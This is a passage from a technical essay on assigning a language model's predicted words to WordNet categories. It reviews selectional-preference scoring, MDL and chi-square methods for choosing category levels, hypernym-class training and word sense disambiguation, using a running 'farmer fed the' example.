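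Some evidence suggests that rarity works better than counting links. Resnik compared both with 38 students' ratings of how similar the nouns in 28 pairs were. Similarity based on information content correlated with the ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.66 for similarity based on the number of links and about 0.90 for individual people. Another measure, which takes the logarithm of the path length, did better than information content on these pairs but worse on a larger set. These results are evidence against using raw link counts, but they don't show that rarity is the best replacement.

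### Comparing a text with a baseline

Much of the work on choosing how general a category should be comes from research on selectional preferences, the kinds of noun that a verb tends to take. In a corpus, "eat" might have "pizza", "lobster" and a hundred other objects, which a researcher wants to summarise as "food". Choosing a category for the nouns that a model predicts after "The farmer fed the" is much the same problem.

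Resnik, in *Selectional Preference and Sense Disambiguation* (1997), compared how often a category occurs with a given verb and how often it occurs with verbs in general. After "buzz", for example, the probability of an insect as subject goes up and that of a person goes down. The strength of a verb's preference is the sum of these changes over all categories:

S(v) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | v) log<sub>2</sub> [P(c | v) / P(c)]

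The association score of one category is its share of that sum:

A(v, c) = P(c | v) log<sub>2</sub> [P(c | v) / P(c)] / S(v)

Resnik generalised a noun by choosing the highest-scoring category above it. For "letter" as the object of "write", this was "writing", and for "driver" as the object of "warn", it was "person".

The same score works for a model's predictions, with the text in place of the verb and the model's average over many texts as the baseline. In the table below, the shares after "The farmer fed the" come from the six placed nouns, and the baselines are invented. The table omits S(v) because it is the same for every category.

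| Category | Share in this text | Baseline | Information content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| organism | 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| animal | 0.88 | 0.04 | 4.64 | 3.91 |
| mammal | 0.66 | 0.025 | 5.32 | 3.11 |
| dog | 0.37 | 0.008 | 6.97 | 2.02 |

"Animal" is the best of these three categories. "Organism" covers slightly more of the prediction, but it is common in any text because it includes people. "Dog" is much rarer in general but covers only about a third of the prediction.

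The method does worse with words that the text makes unlikely. If people make up 20 per cent of nouns in general and 7 per cent here, "person" gets a negative score, and the highest-scoring category above "baby" is "organism", because it also includes the dogs and chickens. *Class-Based Probability Estimation Using a Semantic Hierarchy* (Clark and Weir, 2002) makes this objection with the example of eating a location. Nobody eats locations, so the method is likely to choose "entity", whose score is too high to reflect how odd the combination is.

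The headings also no longer form a cut, because "baby" is now under "organism" and "dog" is under "animal", which is itself a kind of organism. Agirre and Martinez, in *Integrating selectional preferences in WordNet*, used a pruning rule that removes such nesting. They kept the category with the highest estimated probability, deleted every category above and below it, and repeated this with the rest. Applied to the scores in the table, the rule would keep "animal" and delete "organism", so "baby" could go under "person". The rule would not work on plain category totals, because a category's total is never lower than that of any category below it, so the rule would keep "entity" and delete everything else.

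### Choosing a whole cut at once

Li and Abe, in *Generalizing Case Frames Using a Thesaurus and the MDL Principle* (1995), chose all the headings together. MDL stands for minimum description length, a principle from information theory. It favours the model for which the model and the data together take the fewest bits to write down. A cut with many headings fits the data closely but takes more bits to describe. For *n* observed words and a cut with K + 1 headings, the length to minimise is

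L = (K/2) log<sub>2</sub> n − Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> P(w<sub>i</sub>)

The first term is the cost of the headings. Their totals must add up to one, so only K of them are free, and each takes about half of log<sub>2</sub> n bits to record with the precision that *n* observations justify. The second term is the cost of the observed words, w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>n</sub>. Li and Abe assumed that all words under a heading are equally likely, so

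P(w) = f(C) / (n · |C|)

where f(C) is the number of observations under heading *C* and |C| is the number of words it contains. This assumption suits a reader who sees only a heading's total and has no way of knowing that most of it belongs to "cow".

Their example uses ten subjects of the verb "fly": "bird" four times, and "crow", "eagle" and "bee" twice each. The taxonomy divides "animal" into "bird", which contains the words "swallow", "crow", "eagle" and "bird", and "insect", which contains "bug", "bee" and "insect". One possible cut has the two headings BIRD and INSECT. K is 1, so the headings need half of log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 1.66 bits. BIRD has eight of the ten observations and four words, so each word has a probability of 0.8/4 = 0.2 and needs 2.32 bits per observation. INSECT has two observations and three words, so each word has a probability of 0.067 and needs 3.91 bits per observation.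 The ten observations need 26.39 bits, and the total with the headings is 28.05 bits.

This is the shortest of the five possible cuts, but it is only 0.02 bits shorter than the single heading ANIMAL, so a different number of observations could change the result. In the table, the column for ten observations gives Li and Abe's figures. The other columns use the same formula and proportions with different values of *n*.

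| Cut | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 12 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL | 14.04 | 28.07 | 33.69 | 56.15 |
| BIRD, INSECT | 14.36 | 28.05 | 33.46 | 54.94 |
| BIRD, bug, bee, insect | 15.09 | 28.20 | 33.24 | 52.92 |
| swallow, crow, eagle, bird, INSECT | 15.84 | 29.03 | 34.04 | 53.42 |
| all seven words | 16.58 | 29.19 | 33.82 | 51.40 |

With five observations, the shortest description uses ANIMAL, with ten it uses BIRD and INSECT, with twelve it splits the insects, and with twenty it uses no grouping.

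For a corpus this behaviour is sensible, because more data justify finer distinctions. But a language model gives exact probabilities rather than a sample, so the analyst has to invent an *n*, and that number decides how general the headings are. Dividing the formula by *n* shows that each extra heading has to save at least log<sub>2</sub>(n)/(2n) bits per prediction, which is 0.166 bits for an *n* of 10, 0.033 for 100 and 0.005 for 1,000. It is more honest to set this threshold directly and publish it, or to limit the headings to a number that a reader can take in.

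Li and Abe's algorithm for finding the best cut is still useful with such a penalty. It starts at the bottom of the tree and, at each node, compares the penalty for a single heading with the total penalty for the best set of headings found below it. If the single heading has the lower penalty, it replaces the set. This finds the best cut without trying every possible cut, which matters because the number of cuts grows exponentially with the size of the tree. The best cut will differ from one text to the next, so a researcher who wants to compare texts should fit one cut to the average distribution and use it for all of them.

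On 126,084 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the method produced headings at quite different depths. For the objects of "eat", the largest were "food" (0.39), "life form" (0.11), "measure" (0.10) and "artefact" (0.08). The method combined animals and plants into "life form" but kept "food" separate from other substances, as a human editor might. "Artefact" appears because of phrases such as "as if eating rope".

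Li and Abe also tested whether the categories helped a program decide what a prepositional phrase modifies. In "ate strawberries with a spoon", for example, "with a spoon" modifies "ate". Their method and Resnik's each gave an answer for 85 of 172 cases (49.4 per cent). Li and Abe's answers were right 88.2 per cent of the time and Resnik's 84.7 per cent. The difference is three phrases, so the test is no reason to prefer either method.

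WordNet also isn't the kind of tree the method requires. Many predicted words, such as "animal", have other words below them, and some have more than one parent. When Clark and Weir ran a later implementation by Diana McCarthy, many of its cuts reached "entity". They traced this to "person" having two parents. Removing its link to one of them, "causal agent", seemed to solve the problem, so a single link can change how general every heading in a table is.

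### Testing each step upward

Clark and Weir's own method starts at a word's synset and climbs one level at a time for as long as the categories side by side at each level behave alike. To decide whether "canine" can stand in for "dog" as the subject of "run", they compared the children of "canine". In their corpus, dogs were subjects about 633 times, and about 13 of these were with "run". Foxes were subjects 72 times and never ran. A chi-square test measures whether such differences are larger than chance would produce. Clark and Weir mainly used the version

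G<sup>2</sup> = 2 Σ o ln(o/e)

where *o* is an observed count and *e* is the count expected if all the children took the verb equally often. For "canine" G<sup>2</sup> was 3.8, well below the 12.6 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the procedure moved up. For the children of "liquid" as objects of "drink" it was 29.0, which is significant even at the 0.05 per cent level. Beverages were objects of "drink" in about 10 per cent of their occurrences as objects, water in 3.5 per cent and ink never. "Liquid" would therefore be too broad a heading, and the climb stops below it.

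The rule guards against headings that mislead even when their totals are correct. A heading such as "bird" suggests that birds in general are likely. After "The farmer fed the", "chicken" and "duck" are probably much more likely than usual and "penguin" hardly more likely, so "domestic fowl" would be a more accurate heading. The test finds such differences because it compares how strongly each neighbouring category is associated with the verb, regardless of the category's overall frequency.

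Clark and Weir's method, like Li and Abe's, depends on the amount of data. They ran it on 6,000 combinations of noun and verb. At a significance level of 5 per cent, it moved up an average of 2.8 steps in the hierarchy with all their data and 5.6 steps with the counts reduced to a hundredth. Four times as many observations in the same proportions would raise the value for "canine" from 3.8 to 15.2 and reverse the decision. With a model's exact probabilities, no difference between neighbouring categories is due to sampling, so a significance test doesn't apply. The researcher can still keep the comparison and set a tolerance, for example by moving up only if the text has changed the probabilities of all the children by similar factors.

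Clark and Weir compared the three approaches on a task where a program had to decide which of two verbs takes a given noun as its object. They trained on about 1.3 million verb–object pairs and tested on 3,000. The chi-square method was right in 73 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the significance level. The description-length method was right in 68.3 per cent and Resnik's score in 63.9 per cent. Both moved up the WordNet hierarchy by more than four levels on average, and Clark and Weir concluded that these two methods generalised too far for the task.

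The test may be more complex than it needs to be, though. A much simpler rule, which searched upward from the noun and stopped at the first category with any observations for the verb, moved up 0.9 levels on average and scored 73.6 per cent. Success at the task depends on accurate estimates for single nouns, which favours categories close to the word. Clark and Weir say that the best level for estimating probabilities may not match intuition. Their results don't show which headings would help a person read a list of predictions.

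### Hypernym classes in training

In *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction*, Bai, Sordoni and colleagues (2022) tested categories at different levels of generality in neural language models. They trained the models to predict WordNet categories first and words later, hoping that what the models learned about common words would help them predict rarer words in the same category.

Their program assigns a word to a class if WordNet lists it as a noun, at least one of its senses is deep enough, and it occurs less often in the training text than a set limit. The program goes through the noun senses from most to least common, takes the first whose path from the root is long enough, and uses the category at a fixed depth on that path as the class. At depth six, "iron" and "magnesium" are both classed as "metallic element", and "desk" is classed as "instrumentality". A word whose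 usual sense is too close to the root may therefore get its class from a rarer, deeper sense.

During an early phase of training, the program replaced all mapped words in some batches with their classes, so the model had to predict "metallic element" where the text had "magnesium". After this phase, the model trained only on the original words, so it doesn't use WordNet once training is finished.

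Bai and colleagues judged the result by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. They compared depths using a small model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens.

| Depth of the classes | Number of classes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
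| no classes | 0 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 145 | 34.54 |
| 5 | 1,169 | 34.29 |
| 6 | 3,383 | 34.05 |
| 7 | 6,604 | 34.37 |
| 8 | 9,063 | 34.25 |

The 145 broadest classes gave no benefit, and depth six did best. Bai and colleagues expected a middle depth to work best, and they take these results as support. The evidence is weak, because the differences are small, each depth has only one result, and depth eight did better than depth seven.

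The frequency limit had effects of the same size. At depth six, a limit of 5,000 occurrences gave a perplexity of 34.50, which is no improvement, while a limit of 6,000 gave 34.05. The two settings differ by only 236 words. Either these words matter a great deal or results vary this much from run to run, and in both cases the ranking of depths is uncertain.

Removing the limit clearly hurt the model, raising perplexity to 40.10. It mapped only 776 more words than a limit of 8,000 did, but each of those words occurs more than 8,000 times. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model learns common words well without help, and that including them makes a few classes far larger than the rest. Common words cause a similar problem in a table of category totals, where one common word can supply nearly all of a category's probability.

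Many tokens never received a class. In WikiText-103, whose vocabulary consists of whole words, the program mapped 71,567 of 271,121 entries, or 26 per cent. In a dataset of scientific abstracts, whose vocabulary consists of word pieces, it mapped 5,969 of 48,935, or 12 per cent. The different frequency limits, 1,000 for the abstracts and 6,000 for Wikipedia, may explain part of the gap. But today's language models also use mostly word pieces, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for them.

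The method slightly improved every model that Bai and colleagues tried. On Wikipedia text, test perplexity fell from 36.5 to 35.9 for the small model and from 17.1 to 17.0 for the largest. At every level of word frequency, the version of a model trained with classes gave the correct word a higher probability more often than the version trained without them did, and its lead grew as words became rarer. By contrast, a well-tuned model beat a poorly tuned one on all words except the rarest.

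Two other designs kept class prediction throughout training, and both did worse than using no classes. In one, the model predicted the word and its class side by side, which gave perplexities between 35.97 and 46.06 depending on the set-up. In the other, adaptive softmax, it first predicted the class and then the word within it, which gave 36.32. Bai and colleagues blame the failure of adaptive softmax on choosing each word's sense without considering context. If "iron" always counts as a metal, the model must predict "metallic element" before "iron" even when the text is about ironing shirts. The successful version avoids this problem because its last phase uses only the original words.

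Adaptive softmax, like the entropy identity, splits a prediction into a category and a word given that category. The identity holds for any cut, however badly the categories suit the model, because it only rearranges probabilities the model has already produced. But a model that must predict through the categories has to learn them, and errors in the categories make its predictions worse.

These experiments trained models rather than interpreting them, so the best depth for training may not be the best for a reader. A table with 3,383 headings is too long to take in. At depth six, all four animals in the farmer example also become "organism", which is too broad to be informative. WordNet's supersenses are ready-made coarse categories that would sort the farmer's six nouns into animals, people and events.

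## How should a word with several meanings be counted?

Supersenses sort the farmer's nouns into animals, people and events only if "chicken" means the bird. WordNet has four noun senses for the word, and HyperDic puts each in a different class. The meat is a food, the bird is an animal, the coward is a person, and the contest of nerves is an event. In the worked example, someone chose the bird sense by hand, but a program that groups thousands of predictions needs a rule for choosing among senses.

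The general formula for a category total has two factors for each word:

T(c) = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w) · q(c | w)

P(w) is still the probability of the word. The new factor, q(c | w), is the probability that the word is used in a sense under category *c*, given the text so far. It is the sum of the shares of all the word's senses that have *c* at any level above them. The earlier formula is the special case in which one sense of each word has a share of 1.

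The second factor, q, is difficult to obtain. An ordinary language model has one unembedding vector for the token "chicken" and gives it one probability, whatever the word is going to mean, so q must come from another source. Choosing the wrong sense doesn't change a heading's total if the right sense falls under the same heading. For example, the meat, the bird and the coward are all physical entities, so a total for "physical entity" would need to exclude only the contest.

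### Four ways to count "chicken"

The table applies four rules to the 0.18 that the model gives "chicken" and leaves the other words unchanged. The third rule needs counts from texts in which people have labelled each word's sense. This example uses invented counts of six uses for the meat and four for the bird.

| Rule | animal | food | person | event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sense in WordNet | 0.540 | 0.180 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
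| Equal shares for the four noun senses | 0.585 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Shares from labelled text | 0.612 | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Best sense in "The farmer fed the chicken" | 0.720 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

The first-sense rule is the easiest to program but does worst here, because WordNet lists the meat sense of *chicken* first. Merriam-Webster and WordWeb both begin with the bird, though Merriam-Webster mentions the meat within the same sense. With either dictionary's order, the rule would give animals 0.72.

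WordNet's sense order is also old. According to the WordNet 3.0 documentation, it comes from labelled texts last updated in 2001 and should not be taken as an accurate guide to frequency. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) found that the first sense was correct for 61.6 per cent of 4,861 ambiguous words in running text.

Splitting a word's probability equally among its senses avoids relying on their order, but gives the contest as much weight as the bird. The error grows with the number of senses. "Dog" has seven noun senses and only one is an animal, so only 0.043 of its 0.30 would count toward the animal total. This alone would lower that total from 0.585 to 0.328, and splitting "horse" and "cat" would lower it further. Everyday words tend to have the most senses, so the rule is least suitable for the words a model predicts most often.

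Weighting each sense by its share in labelled text keeps the less common senses without exaggerating them. The usual source is SemCor, a collection of English texts with 226,036 sense labels, but its labels seem to favour the first sense listed in WordNet. When Philippov and colleagues relabelled the whole collection with GPT-5.5, the new labels differed from the originals in 21.3 per cent of cases, and the proportion of first senses fell from 73.7 to 68.1 per cent.

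These disagreements may not all be errors in SemCor, but there is good evidence that the new labels are better overall. When the researchers retrained three older disambiguation programs on the new labels, changing nothing else, the programs scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on a separate test labelled by people. All of the gain came from words whose correct sense was not the first. Shares based on the original SemCor labels would therefore probably give the first sense too much weight.

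A more basic problem is that these shares ignore the text, so "chicken" would be 60 per cent food whether the passage was about a farmyard or a restaurant. Bai and colleagues said one of their training methods failed because it too ignored context. Only the last rule in the table uses the sentence, and only that rule puts all of the 0.18 in the group a reader would choose.

Some tests of models' word vectors leave out ambiguous words. That would not work here, because all six nouns in the example have several senses in WordNet and there would be nothing left to group.

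### Why a predicted word is harder than a written one

Programs that disambiguate words usually work on finished text, but a predicted word has no text after it yet. "The farmer fed the chicken" suggests the bird, but if the next words are "to the dogs", "chicken" probably means the meat.

A word's meaning can depend on the text that follows it. Philippov and colleagues used the test sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", in which "study" may mean a piece of research or the document that describes it. Three lexicographers all chose the document, because the next sentence calls it "the report". When a model predicts "study", neither the rest of the sentence nor the next one has been written yet.

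Arefyev, Sheludko and Aleksashina (2020), in *Combining Neural Language Models for Word Sense Induction*, give a formula that shows what is missing. They wanted to find words that could replace an ambiguous word in a Russian text, using one model that reads from the left and another that reads from the right. If the left context *l* and the right context *r* are independent given the word, then

P(w | l, r) ∝ P(w | l) · P(w | r) / P(w)

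A next-token distribution supplies only P(w | l). The rest of the formula raises words that suit what follows and lowers words that don't. Combining the two sides gave the best results in nearly all of their comparisons. They also report that when the ambiguous word opens a sentence, the left-to-right model predicts every word that can open one, so the list has nothing to do with the ambiguous word's meaning.

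A predicted word also has no intended meaning. The 0.18 probability of "chicken" covers every continuation that begins with that word, including those about birds and those about dinner. The model's internal state may already favour one of them, but we can't tell from the token's probability alone.

A researcher can still define the share of each sense by what the model would write next. They can add "chicken" to the text, let the model continue it twenty times, and disambiguate the word in each result. If seventeen continuations are about the bird and three about the meat, the shares are 0.85 and 0.15. Animals then get 0.54 + 0.153 = 0.693, and food gets 0.027. This is probably the most faithful of the methods, but it takes a lot of computation. A single prediction with 300 candidate words would need 6,000 continuations. The method also measures how the model uses the word afterwards, which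 doesn't prove that the model represented one particular sense when it predicted the word.

A model can be built to provide the shares directly. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) describes PolyLM, a small model from 2021 that learns several vectors for each word, one per sense. PolyLM computes a word's probability by adding the probabilities of its senses, so both factors in the formula for T(c) come from the model. The senses have no names, though, so someone would still have to match them to WordNet.

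When a word can be a noun or a verb, looking up all its synsets mixes the two, so the program should first check which uses are possible in the sentence. After "The farmer fed the", a verb is impossible, so the program can ignore the sense of "dog" that means to chase. After "They saw her", "duck" could be a bird or a movement, and only the words that follow, such as "in the pond" or "under the table", show which. A part-of-speech tagger can estimate how often each use occurs by labelling "duck" in the model's continuations of the sentence. If it is a noun in 40 per cent of them, 40 per cent of its probability should go to noun categories and the rest to the verb hierarchy.

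### Related and unrelated meanings

The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money are homonyms, words that share a form but have unrelated meanings. A sentence normally uses only one of these meanings. If a program gives each a share of 0.5, the split reflects uncertainty about which one is meant, which more text would usually resolve.

The meat and bird meanings are a different case, because "lamb", "duck" and "turkey" also name both an animal and its meat. Linguists call such a recurring pattern regular polysemy. Other examples are institutions and their buildings ("school", "church") and activities and their results, a pattern Philippov and colleagues found in "study", "discovery", "creation", "negotiation" and "sale". More text doesn't always show which meaning to count, since a writer can use both at once. In "the school by the river has hired a new teacher", "school" means both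 the building by the river and the institution that hired the teacher.

WordNet gives the two meanings separate synsets, often under distant headings, though it connects them in other ways. For example, HyperDic lists the meat among the parts of the bird, but a program that follows only hypernym links can't get from the meat to "animal".

Philippov and colleagues also used 100 words with several meanings to check how well groupings of WordNet senses match five professional dictionaries. Grouping senses by their top-level hypernym agreed with the dictionaries' consensus 40.6 per cent of the time, and grouping them by supersense 58.1 per cent. Their own set of concepts, developed at the company Glite for a learners' dictionary, reached 76.5 per cent. Hypernyms are therefore a poor guide to which meanings lexicographers regard as distinct.

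This is a reason to treat the two kinds of ambiguity differently. Dividing the probability makes sense for homonyms. For a regular pair, a joint heading such as "animals and their meat" is often better. In the farmer example, this heading gets 0.72 under every rule in the table except equal shares, which give it 0.63. A researcher who needs to separate animals from meat can't use the joint heading, and should report how much of each total comes from words that could also belong to the other category.

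### SenseBERT

SenseBERT, an early attempt to build the categories into a model, is a version of BERT that predicts a hidden word's supersense as well as the word itself. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2019) gave the model a second output with one vector for each of WordNet's 45 supersenses. This output produces probabilities in the same way as the word output.

The training needed no texts with sense labels. For each hidden word *w*, the program looked up all the word's synsets and collected their supersenses into a set of allowed answers, L(w). For "bass" this set includes food, animal, artefact and person. The first part of the training penalty was

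−log Σ<sub>s ∈ L(w)</sub> p(s | text)

This loss is small when the allowed supersenses together get most of the probability, however it is divided among them. The model learns to choose among them because different words appear in the same contexts. Levine and colleagues give the example "This ___ is delicious", where the hidden word might be "bass", "chocolate" or "pickle". "Bass" can also be an artefact, "chocolate" an attribute (the colour) and "pickle" a state (a difficult situation). The model sees the same sentence each time, and food is the only supersense allowed for all three words, so food gains probability.

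They worried that the model might settle too early on one allowed supersense and neglect the others. A second penalty therefore rewards an even spread over the allowed set:

−(1/|L(w)|) Σ<sub>s ∈ L(w)</sub> log p(s | text)

This skews the output, when read as category totals, towards meanings that the words have in other contexts. If the three words are equally common in the gap and each has only the two supersenses mentioned, the probabilities that minimise the two penalties together are 68 per cent for food and about 11 per cent for each of the other three supersenses, even though the hidden word is a food every time.

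Words with a single supersense reduce this problem. "Sword" can only be an artefact, so it gives the model an exact label. If half the words in the gap had food as their only supersense, the best figure for food in the same calculation would rise from 68 to 86 per cent. Levine and colleagues trained SenseBERT more on such words. BERT's training hides 15 per cent of the words in a passage. SenseBERT's training hid half of the single-supersense words, up to a limit of 40 per cent of all hidden words, and chose the rest at random.

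Like Mircea, they excluded function words, word pieces and very short words. Without this filter, "he" would have counted as helium or the Hebrew language.

They tested whether the model could assign the right supersense to each of 7,253 words in context. In one version, they left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output vectors. In the other, they trained the whole model further on SemCor. In a separate test, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

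| Test | BERT Base | BERT Large | SenseBERT Base | SenseBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersenses, model unchanged | 65.1 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| Supersenses, model trained further | 79.2 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Word in Context | not reported | 69.6 | 70.3 | 72.1 |

The extra training made supersenses easier to read from the model's vectors, by 10 to 12 points. The advantage shrank to between 2.6 and 3.8 points once both models had trained on SemCor. SenseBERT did about as well as BERT on general language tests, averaging 77.9 against 77.5, so the second task did little harm.

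These tests all used words that the model could see. For hidden words, which are closer to predictions, Levine and colleagues show a few sensible examples but don't report accuracy. The training also doesn't require SenseBERT's word and supersense outputs to agree. The model could give animal words a total probability of 60 per cent but the supersense "animal" only 40 per cent. The supersense output is therefore a separate prediction and can't replace category totals computed from the word output.

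### Letting the other predicted words decide

The other predicted words often show which sense is likely. After "The farmer fed the", the alternatives to "chicken" are "dog", "horse" and "cat". After "For dinner we had roast", they might be "beef" and "potatoes".

Researchers use a language model's word predictions in word sense induction, which sorts the uses of a word by meaning without a dictionary. The model first lists words that could replace the ambiguous word in each sentence. A program then turns each list into a vector and clusters sentences with similar lists. For "build", Arefyev and colleagues give substitutes that include "manufacture", "assemble" and "export" when the sentence is about goods, and "erect" and "rebuild" when it is about houses.

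A next-token distribution is already a list of this kind. A simple rule would choose the sense whose category has the most probability from the other words. In the farmer example, animals have 0.54 without "chicken", people 0.06, events 0.04 and food nothing, so the rule chooses the bird and the animal total rises to 0.72. But the rule favours whichever category is already largest, so the totals will make a prediction look more concentrated in one category than it is.

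It also assumes that words competing for the same position are related in meaning. Kokosinskii and Arefyev (2024), in *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction*, point out that this often fails. If the model can't see the ambiguous word, its suggestions fit the sentence but may be unrelated to that word. For example, "fire" fits after "The farmer fed the" but is unrelated to "chickens".

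One remedy is to keep the word and have the model predict others like it. For "This cat is cute", the model fills the gap in "This cat (or even ___) is cute". A left-to-right model could continue "The farmer fed the chicken and the", where "ducks" would point to the bird and "potatoes" to the meat. In the Russian experiments, however, the word after "and" was often a verb that began a new clause, and patterns of this type generally made the best methods worse.

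Neighbouring words also help little with regular polysemy, because they tend to share the ambiguity. After "She bought a", a model might predict "chicken", "duck", "turkey" and "lamb". Each could mean the live animal or its meat, so none of them shows which meaning the others have. The method works better for homonyms and for words like "mouse", whose two meanings have quite different neighbours.

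Biemann, Faralli and colleagues (2017) use "mouse" as the main example in *A Framework for Enriching Lexical Semantic Resources with Distributional Semantics*. Their program collects the words that occur in the same grammatical contexts as "mouse", links those that resemble each other, and splits the resulting network into clusters. One cluster contains "rat", "rodent" and "monkey", and the other contains "keyboard", "printer" and "computer".

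The program then names each cluster with a hypernym. It finds candidates in ordinary text by searching for phrases such as "animals such as rats". For a cluster *C* around the word *t*, it scores a candidate *h* by multiplying two sums:

relevance = Σ<sub>w ∈ C</sub> rel(t, w) · freq(w, h)

coverage = Σ<sub>w ∈ C</sub> min(freq(w, h), 1)

Here rel(t, w) measures how closely *w* is related to *t*, and freq(w, h) is how often *w* appears in the text as a kind of *h*. Coverage is the number of words in the cluster that have the hypernym at least once, and it keeps one word from determining the whole cluster's label. Suppose "rat", "rodent" and "monkey" have relatedness scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and appear as kinds of animal 10, 5 and 20 times. "Animal" then has a relevance of 21.5 and a coverage of 3, so its score is 21.5 × 3 = 64.5. If "rat" also appears as a kind of pest 30 times, and the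 other two words never do, "pest" has a higher relevance, 24, but a coverage of 1, so its score is only 24. The program labels its two clusters "mouse (animal)" and "mouse (device)".

The words in a cluster can also be ambiguous. "Keyboard", for example, can mean a musical instrument. The program therefore compares the neighbours of each of a word's senses with the rest of the cluster and picks the closest match. Biemann and colleagues report that this is right for well over 90 per cent of noun senses. Any hierarchy built from words needs this step. Schmelzeisen and Staab (2019) note in *Learning Taxonomies of Concepts and not Words using Contextualized Word Representations* that most automatically built taxonomies mix up senses, which breaks the transitivity that category totals need. For example, a field mouse is a mouse and a mouse can be a device, but a field mouse isn't a device.

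Finding a word's senses remains difficult. Mosolova and colleagues tested several systems on a sample of SemCor that kept the natural mix of single-sense and multi-sense words. Their measure, F-B³, has a maximum of 100 and is higher when each cluster contains all the uses of one sense and no others. PolyLM scored 73.0, and LSDP, a method based on substitutes, scored 71.0. They also asked Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to sort the sentences directly, and it scored 64.2.

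No system without a dictionary did better than assuming that every word has one meaning. This did not show up in older tests because they consisted mostly of highly ambiguous words. In ordinary text, many words are used in only one sense, and a system that splits them into several makes errors that the simple assumption avoids. Adding information from Wiktionary produced a result 3.3 per cent better than that of the previous best system. This suggests grouping predictions by starting from a dictionary's senses and using the neighbouring words to choose among them.

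### How accurate are current models?

Current models are very good at choosing the right sense of a word when given a finished text and a list of senses. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models by marking a word in its passage and offering all its WordNet senses. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9 per cent. These differences are too small to rank the three models. The best of the older specialised programs scored 85.2 per cent.

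Models have improved quickly. In a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 82.5 on a set of 400 words, and a human expert scored 91.25 on the same set. Part of the later rise in scores comes from better answer keys. GPT-5.5 scores 91.8 per cent with the labels available in 2025, and corrections by three professional lexicographers add 3.8 points. GPT-5.5 had helped to select the words they reviewed, which might have favoured it, but Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and gained 3.3 points from the same corrections.

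The three lexicographers separately chose a WordNet sense for each of 363 words where the models' answers had differed from the existing label. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5 per cent of the words. They agreed more when the researchers compared their choices by broader categories, and so did the models. In the table, accuracy is the three leading models' average on the 307 words that kept a usable label, and kappa measures the lexicographers' agreement on all 363.

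| Categories compared | Models' accuracy | Lexicographers' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet senses | 66.3% | 0.537 |
| WordNet supersenses | 80.7% | 0.683 |
| Glite's concepts | 87.0% | 0.740 |

Merging senses can only raise accuracy, so some of this gain is automatic. Philippov and colleagues estimated the automatic part by merging senses at random into groups of the same sizes as Glite's. Accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points, compared with 19 to 22 for Glite's groups. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns distinctions between closely related senses.

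This is encouraging for category totals, which depend only on choosing the right heading. But WordNet sometimes puts closely related senses under different headings. In a sentence about a jury, two lexicographers took "evidence" in its everyday sense and one in its legal sense. Readers would hardly notice the difference, but WordNet puts the everyday sense under cognition and the legal one under communication. Choosing one sense over the other would therefore move the word's whole probability to a different row in a table of supersenses.

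Taking the majority answer from several models is a weak safeguard. On the disputed words, the three models agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.788) than with the lexicographers (0.549). For "negotiation" in "negotiation text", all three models chose the sense of a discussion, while every lexicographer chose the activity of negotiating. Hristov's results on choosing a parent show a similar pattern.

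These scores are best treated as an upper limit for predicted words, because the models were given the part of speech and the text on both sides of the word. Adding five sentences before the target sentence and one after it raised the scores of two open models by 0.8 to 0.9 points, though the experiment didn't separate the effects of earlier and later text. Shuffling the list of senses lowered accuracy by only 0.23 points on average, so the models weren't just picking the first sense.

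Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Disambiguating 300 predicted words in each of 1,000 texts takes 300,000 decisions. At the prices Philippov and colleagues report, these would cost about $3,200 with GPT-5.5 at its most thorough setting, and about $11 with Gemma 4 31B, an open model that scored 92.4 per cent. Sampling twenty continuations for each word would multiply these costs by twenty, not including the cost of generating the continuations.

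Some words are used in a sense that WordNet does not list. For 57 of the 363 words, at least one lexicographer marked the meaning as missing from WordNet. For the "input" in "input field", WordNet offered a component of production and a signal going into an electronic system, and two of the three lexicographers declined to choose. A program that must always pick a sense would put such a word under the wrong heading. A better method is to let the shares of the listed senses add up to less than one and count the remainder as unplaced.

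## What happens to rare words, word pieces and words the taxonomy lacks?

A missing sense leaves part of a word's probability unplaced, but often a program can't place the word at all. In the farmer example, "hungry" and the tokens that nobody looked up together had 0.18 of the probability, a quarter as much as all the animals. Probability is left unplaced for four main reasons, which bias the totals differently.

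| Cause | Example | Likely effect on category totals |
|---|---|---|
| The token is only part of a word | "cow" at the start of "cowhand" | Probability goes to the wrong heading or disappears |
| WordNet lacks the word | names, "selfie", technical terms | Totals for people, places and recent inventions are too low |
| The part of speech has no hierarchy | "hungry" | Noun totals fall by an amount that depends on the grammar of the text |
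| The token is below the cutoff | any unlikely word | Totals are too low for categories made up of many unlikely words |

Several of these problems can affect the same word. A tokeniser will probably split a rare technical term into pieces, the term's probability may be below the cutoff, and WordNet may not list it. Fixing one problem can therefore leave the total unchanged.

### Words made of several tokens

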